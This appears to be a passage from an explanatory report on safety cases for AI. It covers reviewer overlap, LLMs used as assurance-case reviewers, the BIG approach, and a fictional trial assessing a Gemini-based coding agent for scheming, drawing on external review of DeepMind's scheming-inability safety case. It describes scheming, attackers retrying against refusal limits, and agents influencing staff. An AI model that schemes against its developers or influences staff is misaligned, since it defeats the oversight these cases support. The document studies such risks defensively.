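In the case about aircraft spacing, all four shared findings concerned evidence that did not support the claim. For example, the case gave four reasons why the design of flight-crew training was valid, but three of them showed only that someone had specified parts of the training. Reviewer A stopped marking one repeated instance of this flaw, so the recorded overlap is probably lower than the true overlap. But the reviewers also made 13 findings of other types and shared none of them.

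The SMIRK team's method for estimating undiscovered problems gives $10 \times 8 / 4 = 20$ flaws for the airspace case, so about six remained undiscovered after two reviews. There may be more, because the method assumes all flaws are equally easy to find. The study is small, and the reviewers were not experts in the systems. They were checking the reasoning, so a flaw does not mean the system was unsafe. Even so, the results are a strong reason to use more than one reviewer.

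Safety cases take a lot of work to review thoroughly. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that one for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu and colleagues had four language models review assurance cases. The models could detect and describe some problems, but they also reported some that didn't exist and made comments too general to be useful, so the paper still recommends human reviewers. Newer models may do better. But if developers use the same model to write and review a safety case, its mistakes become a common cause of failure in both.

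### Safety cases for language models

Developers of the most capable AI models have adopted safety cases from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

A pedestrian detector has one task, which developers can test with labelled pictures. Users of a language model choose the task, and an agent can also run programs and change files, so developers can't list every task and way of failing in advance. The model's behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and documents it receives, so developers may learn little about a product by testing only the model it is built on.

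Some developers therefore argue that a model is unable to cause a certain harm. Failed attempts in testing support this claim only for the instructions and tools the testers used. As with xAI's limit on restricted questions, even a low success rate per attempt can be too high if an attacker can try many times.

Other claims are comparisons, which developers use when there is no correct answer to test against. Lee and colleagues, who based their templates for AI safety cases on a review of 112 studies, give a case study of a government system that evaluates bids for contracts. Suppose two officials choose the same winner in 80 percent of cases, and the software agrees with each of them just as often. This supports a claim that the software is as consistent as an official, but not that it is fair, because all three might favour large companies.

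A comparison also needs a suitable baseline. If the software is no worse than an official on each bid but evaluates a hundred times as many, it can make a hundred times as many mistakes. Developers have to repeat the comparison when a supplier changes the underlying model.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, respond to such problems by arguing about the whole system in which people use a model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the approach, like AMLAS, comes from the University of York. It covers narrow and general-purpose models and keeps established principles such as matching the effort to the risk. Under this approach, two companies using the same language model, one to draft emails and the other to program factory robots, would need different safety cases. Considering the whole system helps developers identify who could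 be hurt and how, but it does not give them a complete list of what the model might do.

### A trial safety case for a coding agent

The factory-robot example resembles a trial by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people. It wanted an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. It required losses below $10 million and a very low risk of injury. The team looked mainly at scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

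Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model could not scheme in a way that caused severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined it, each working about one day a week for three months. They first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns, then checked its logic and searched for evidence against it.

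RobotCorp could not adopt Google's safety case unchanged, because it covered only use inside Google, where the developers could make assumptions about oversight that might be false elsewhere. The outside reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. A model could therefore satisfy Google's claim and still cause unacceptable losses at RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to publish safety cases that their customers can build on.

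Over 12 weeks, the team found serious defeaters and concluded that it could not justify the original plan to use the model throughout the company. It limited the plan to a coding agent for product developers and included the robots' surroundings and the company's software process in the analysis. It also replaced the decision on whether to deploy the agent with a less critical one, whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence before deciding on deployment.

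The team's failure to justify the plan is a useful result, because a method that can only approve systems would be open to Leveson's criticism. But the company was fictional and nobody lost money, so the trial does not show that a real company would reach the same conclusion under commercial pressure. The team also included the developer of the method being tested. The trial produced no final estimate of confidence or remaining risk, and the team had little evidence that the new safeguards would work.

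Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety case can look convincing because its writers have left out awkward facts, a problem they call "pathological coherence". They ask reviewers to check whether a case works only because it defines the system too narrowly, and whether it represents experts who disagree. When they compared their own case with government research on harm caused by employees, they found that the case had not considered whether an AI agent might influence staff or help a malicious employee.

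They also propose that the person who approves a system should write down which parts of the safety case they do not understand, and whether the decision depends on those parts. A chief executive might not know how a particular test works but have good reason to trust the engineers who ran it. But if the executive cannot explain why the result supports deployment, that is a reason to postpone the decision. The team designed tests of this understanding, such as asking the decision-maker to find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument, but did not try them.
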